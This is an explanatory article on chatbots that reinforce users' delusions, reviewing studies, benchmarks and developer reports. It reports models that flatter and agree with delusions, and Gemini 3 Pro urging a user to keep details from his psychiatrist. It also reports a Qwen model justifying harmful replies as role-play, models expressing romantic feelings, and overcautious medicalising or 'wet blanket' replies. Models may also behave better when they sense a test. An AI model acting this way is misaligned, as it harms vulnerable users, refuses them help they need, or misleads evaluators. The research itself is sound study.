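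Inviting a user to test a belief can also go wrong. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 Instant told a user that reality was not a simulation, but suggested perceptual tests to settle the matter. Someone committed to the belief that it was a simulation could interpret any result as support.

### Pointing to people and records

The worker needs information that did not come from them, and the chatbot could say where to find it: "I only know what you've told me. A colleague could tell you whether they had to write the same summary, and you could ask your manager what it's for."

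Tests of chatbots usually check for a different kind of referral, to a doctor, therapist or other source of support. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an imaginary user who slowly became psychotic. Four psychology students rated the replies.

GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the user as ill from day 21, but it offered him more support itself and never advised him to take a break from the chatbot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 took his messages at face value throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated him as ill from day 3 and told him to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days.

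Sterna and colleagues call this last pattern premature medicalisation. If a worker asks about a manager and the chatbot tells them to see a therapist, they still don't know why the meetings were cancelled, and they may also conclude that the chatbot thinks they are mad.

Each model had only one conversation, and the script continued regardless of what the model said, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would follow the advice. Platformer points out that people can easily ignore a message about a crisis line or a suggestion to take a break.

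Some replies discourage outside checks. In one conversation that Nicholls and colleagues studied, Gemini 3 Pro told the user not to give his psychiatrist the details of his "awakening".

### Judging the claim without the conversation

A chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones, so the software could send the bare facts to a fresh copy of the model. If a user suspects that their manager plans to dismiss them, for example, the copy would receive only the facts that two meetings were cancelled and a summary was requested, and would estimate how likely various explanations were. The chatbot could then report, "On their own, these facts are only weak evidence that your manager plans to dismiss you." Allan Brooks did something like this by hand when he asked Gemini a neutral question about his theory.

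The copy should not be told who holds which view. *Syco-bench*, a set of four tests for flattery and deference, includes one that measures whether a model rates an idea more highly when the idea is the user's. Another measures how far the model's position moves towards the user's.

Nicholls and colleagues show when starting a new conversation would help. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and isolated man who came to believe that the world was a simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. The team then sent five models a series of worrying messages from Lee, with either none of the earlier conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it as context. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

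Two of the models became much riskier with the conversation history. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 without it to 2.12 with all of it, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. But GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer with 50 turns of history, because they treated Lee's earlier statements as signs of illness. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. Claude's rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full history. Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky without any history (1.65), so removing the history would not have made it safe.

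These results come from one role-played conversation, with a single reply to most messages. They suggest using a fresh copy of the model to judge the claim and the full history to decide how to talk to the person.

Moore and colleagues found in *DelusionEval* that longer histories also affected how GPT-5.4 related to the user. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of behaviours such as expressing romantic feelings by about six percentage points and lowered the rate at which the model discouraged harm by about four.

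A fresh judgement would also have to exclude anything the product remembers from previous conversations. The effect of this memory on delusional conversations is largely unknown. *DelusionEval* did not include memory, and Moore and colleagues suggest that this might be one reason GPT-4o behaved better in their test than in the original chats. The nearest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found that putting a profile of the user before a question increased inappropriate agreement.

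### Showing who wrote what

An interface could mark the handover in colour, with the note "suggested by the chatbot, not reported by you". The worker could then check where an idea came from without having to remember.

Zindulka and colleagues describe two existing tools that do part of this. HaLLMark keeps a history of a writer's prompts and of what the AI contributed. IdeationWeb arranges ideas in a diagram and uses colours to distinguish the AI's from the user's. HaLLMark's designers focused on accountability, ownership and the rules on disclosing AI use, not memory. Researchers have yet to test whether such marks improve people's memory.

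Marks would help least when the worker most needs them, such as when talking to a friend without the transcript open. If the chatbot rewrites the worker's suspicion and the interface colours the new text as the chatbot's, the mark will encourage the worker to attribute their own idea to the chatbot, an externalising error. Marks also wouldn't prevent dependence neglect.

### Blunt contradiction and paternalism

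If the chatbot simply told the worker they were wrong, they might stop listening or find a more agreeable chatbot. Psychiatrists ask patients about a delusion and how it affects them, but question it only cautiously, because patients can become defensive and lose trust, according to research that Aquilina and colleagues review.

Nicholls and colleagues warn that a sudden change of position after a long period of agreement could feel like abandonment or gaslighting, and leave the user alone with beliefs that the chatbot helped to build. GPT-5.2 sometimes redescribed the earlier conversation as metaphor. Claude Opus 4.5 more often admitted that it had reinforced Lee's beliefs, explained why it was changing course and urged him to contact someone. The researchers think an admission is more credible, but no real user read these replies.

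The worker's chatbot could similarly admit, "I called the cancelled meetings a pattern, and then treated my own guess about a handover as evidence. That was a mistake."

A chatbot can also endanger users by trying too hard to stay on good terms with them. In a few replies, Claude accepted part of the delusion in order to argue against acting on it, telling Lee that his awakening was real but that he shouldn't recruit followers. Gemini 3 Pro did this much more often. The user's safety then depends on whether the chatbot can win an argument based on the delusion's premises.

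The conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs show that disagreement does not always drive people away, although the participants had agreed to be in a study.

A model could also make the opposite mistake and be paternalistic. The worker may be right about the manager, and might need advice on their contract more than a lesson in reasoning. A chatbot that treats every suspicion as a symptom would fail people whose suspicions are correct. In a discussion of the blog post *AI-induced psychosis*, a commenter raises another concern, that a model trained to respond like a therapist might gently go along with a researcher's bad plan instead of pointing out its flaws.

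Platformer reports that when OpenAI had physicians and psychologists assess ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, the experts disagreed about whether a reply was desirable up to 29% of the time.

One safeguard is to test whether a model accepts a user's correct suggestions as well as whether it resists incorrect ones. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures both, so a model that contradicted everybody would score badly.

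### What the benchmarks measure

The first widely reported benchmark for delusional spirals was Spiral-Bench, which the AI researcher Sam Paech released in 2025. Kimi K2, an open model, plays a trusting and easily influenced user in 30 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-5 scores each of the tested model's replies, giving credit for behaviour such as contradicting harmful claims or calming the user, and deducting points for flattery, escalation and agreeing with delusions. In the first results, which are now mainly of historical interest, GPT-5 scored 87 out of 100 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.

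*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced Psychosis-bench, which used 16 scripted scenarios to test eight models. All eight models showed some tendency to perpetuate delusions. The table compares the two benchmarks with later tests.

| Test | Where the user's messages came from | Length | What it scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis-bench | Scenarios based on reported cases | 12 turns | Confirming delusions, enabling harm, suggesting help |
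| Spiral-Bench | Kimi K2 playing a user | 20 turns | Protective and risky behaviours |
| Nicholls and colleagues | A researcher playing a user, then test messages | Up to 116 turns of history | Risk, safety, praise and warmth |
| Sterna and colleagues | A fixed script | 30 messages | Recognising illness and responding to it |
| Aquilina and colleagues | A language model playing 30 characters | 16 turns | The Psychosis-bench scores, plus empathy |
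| *DelusionEval* | 18 real users' logs | Up to 20 messages in the main test | 16 behaviours |

Every score in the table measures only what the chatbot wrote. None of these tests measures whether people can tell who introduced an idea, or how much the chatbot's agreement affected their confidence. *DelusionEval* uses messages from real users, but they wrote them long before the test and never saw the new replies. An excellent score therefore doesn't show whether a model's replies prevent source errors. The memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues measured people's source judgements, but it did not compare different ways for a chatbot to reply.

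Scores can also differ from what users experience. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 14 of these conversations with each of two models, both in the ordinary ChatGPT interface and through the API, the connection that programmers use. Two research assistants graded every reply. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ordinary interface. GPT-5 showed more in the ordinary interface, but the difference was smaller.

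In the ordinary interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. But when Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint two months apart, its behaviour reversed. A model's score may therefore become inaccurate even if its name stays the same.

### Newer and larger models are not always better

All the models tested in *DelusionEval* produced less delusional content than the original chatbots had, but larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones from the same company. GPT-5.4-mini produced delusional content in 11.2% of replies, less often than the full GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced it in 64.1%, compared with 56.0% for the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 showed romantic or similar relational behaviour more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%).

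Having GPT-5.4 reason for longer made no clear difference. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning of one Qwen model and found that it often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case, the model planned to be "alive" within the story through the user's love, without claiming sentience as a scientific fact. A user who believed the story would see only the reply, not the reasoning that treated it as fiction.

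### Developers' rules and reported results

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to model behaviour, now covers possible signs of delusions and mania. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, says that models should acknowledge feelings "without reinforcing harmful or ungrounded beliefs". This is close to summarising what a user says without agreeing with it. Under a new section, models should also support people's ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation.

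Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement than on fixed rules, which Nicholls and colleagues think may help Claude keep its own view under pressure. But they see a drawback in the constitution letting Claude express uncertainty about whether it is conscious. When Lee asked in a first message whether Claude returned his love, Claude said it couldn't give a confident yes or no. It answered much more clearly when it had more of the conversation.

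OpenAI has also changed ChatGPT to send some sensitive conversations to safer models and suggest breaks during long sessions, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. In October 2025, OpenAI said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80% (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025)). The clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o found a smaller reduction, of 39 to 52%, according to Platformer. OpenAI built its tests around cases that its models had handled badly, so the error rates don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

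Reports on more recent models suggest progress but contain little about delusions specifically. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. One would expect this side effect from training a model to agree less.

Anthropic reports mixed results for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 on a set of safety tests that includes user wellbeing. In long conversations, the model did about as well as its predecessor. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the model's behaviour, which is another reason not to judge a product by API tests alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model gives safer replies than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. A slowly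 developing delusion would fit that description, but the claim is about high-risk situations in general.

Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues replaced real names with invented full names, some with professional titles, and they warn that these could look out of place in a casual chat and let a model recognize the test.
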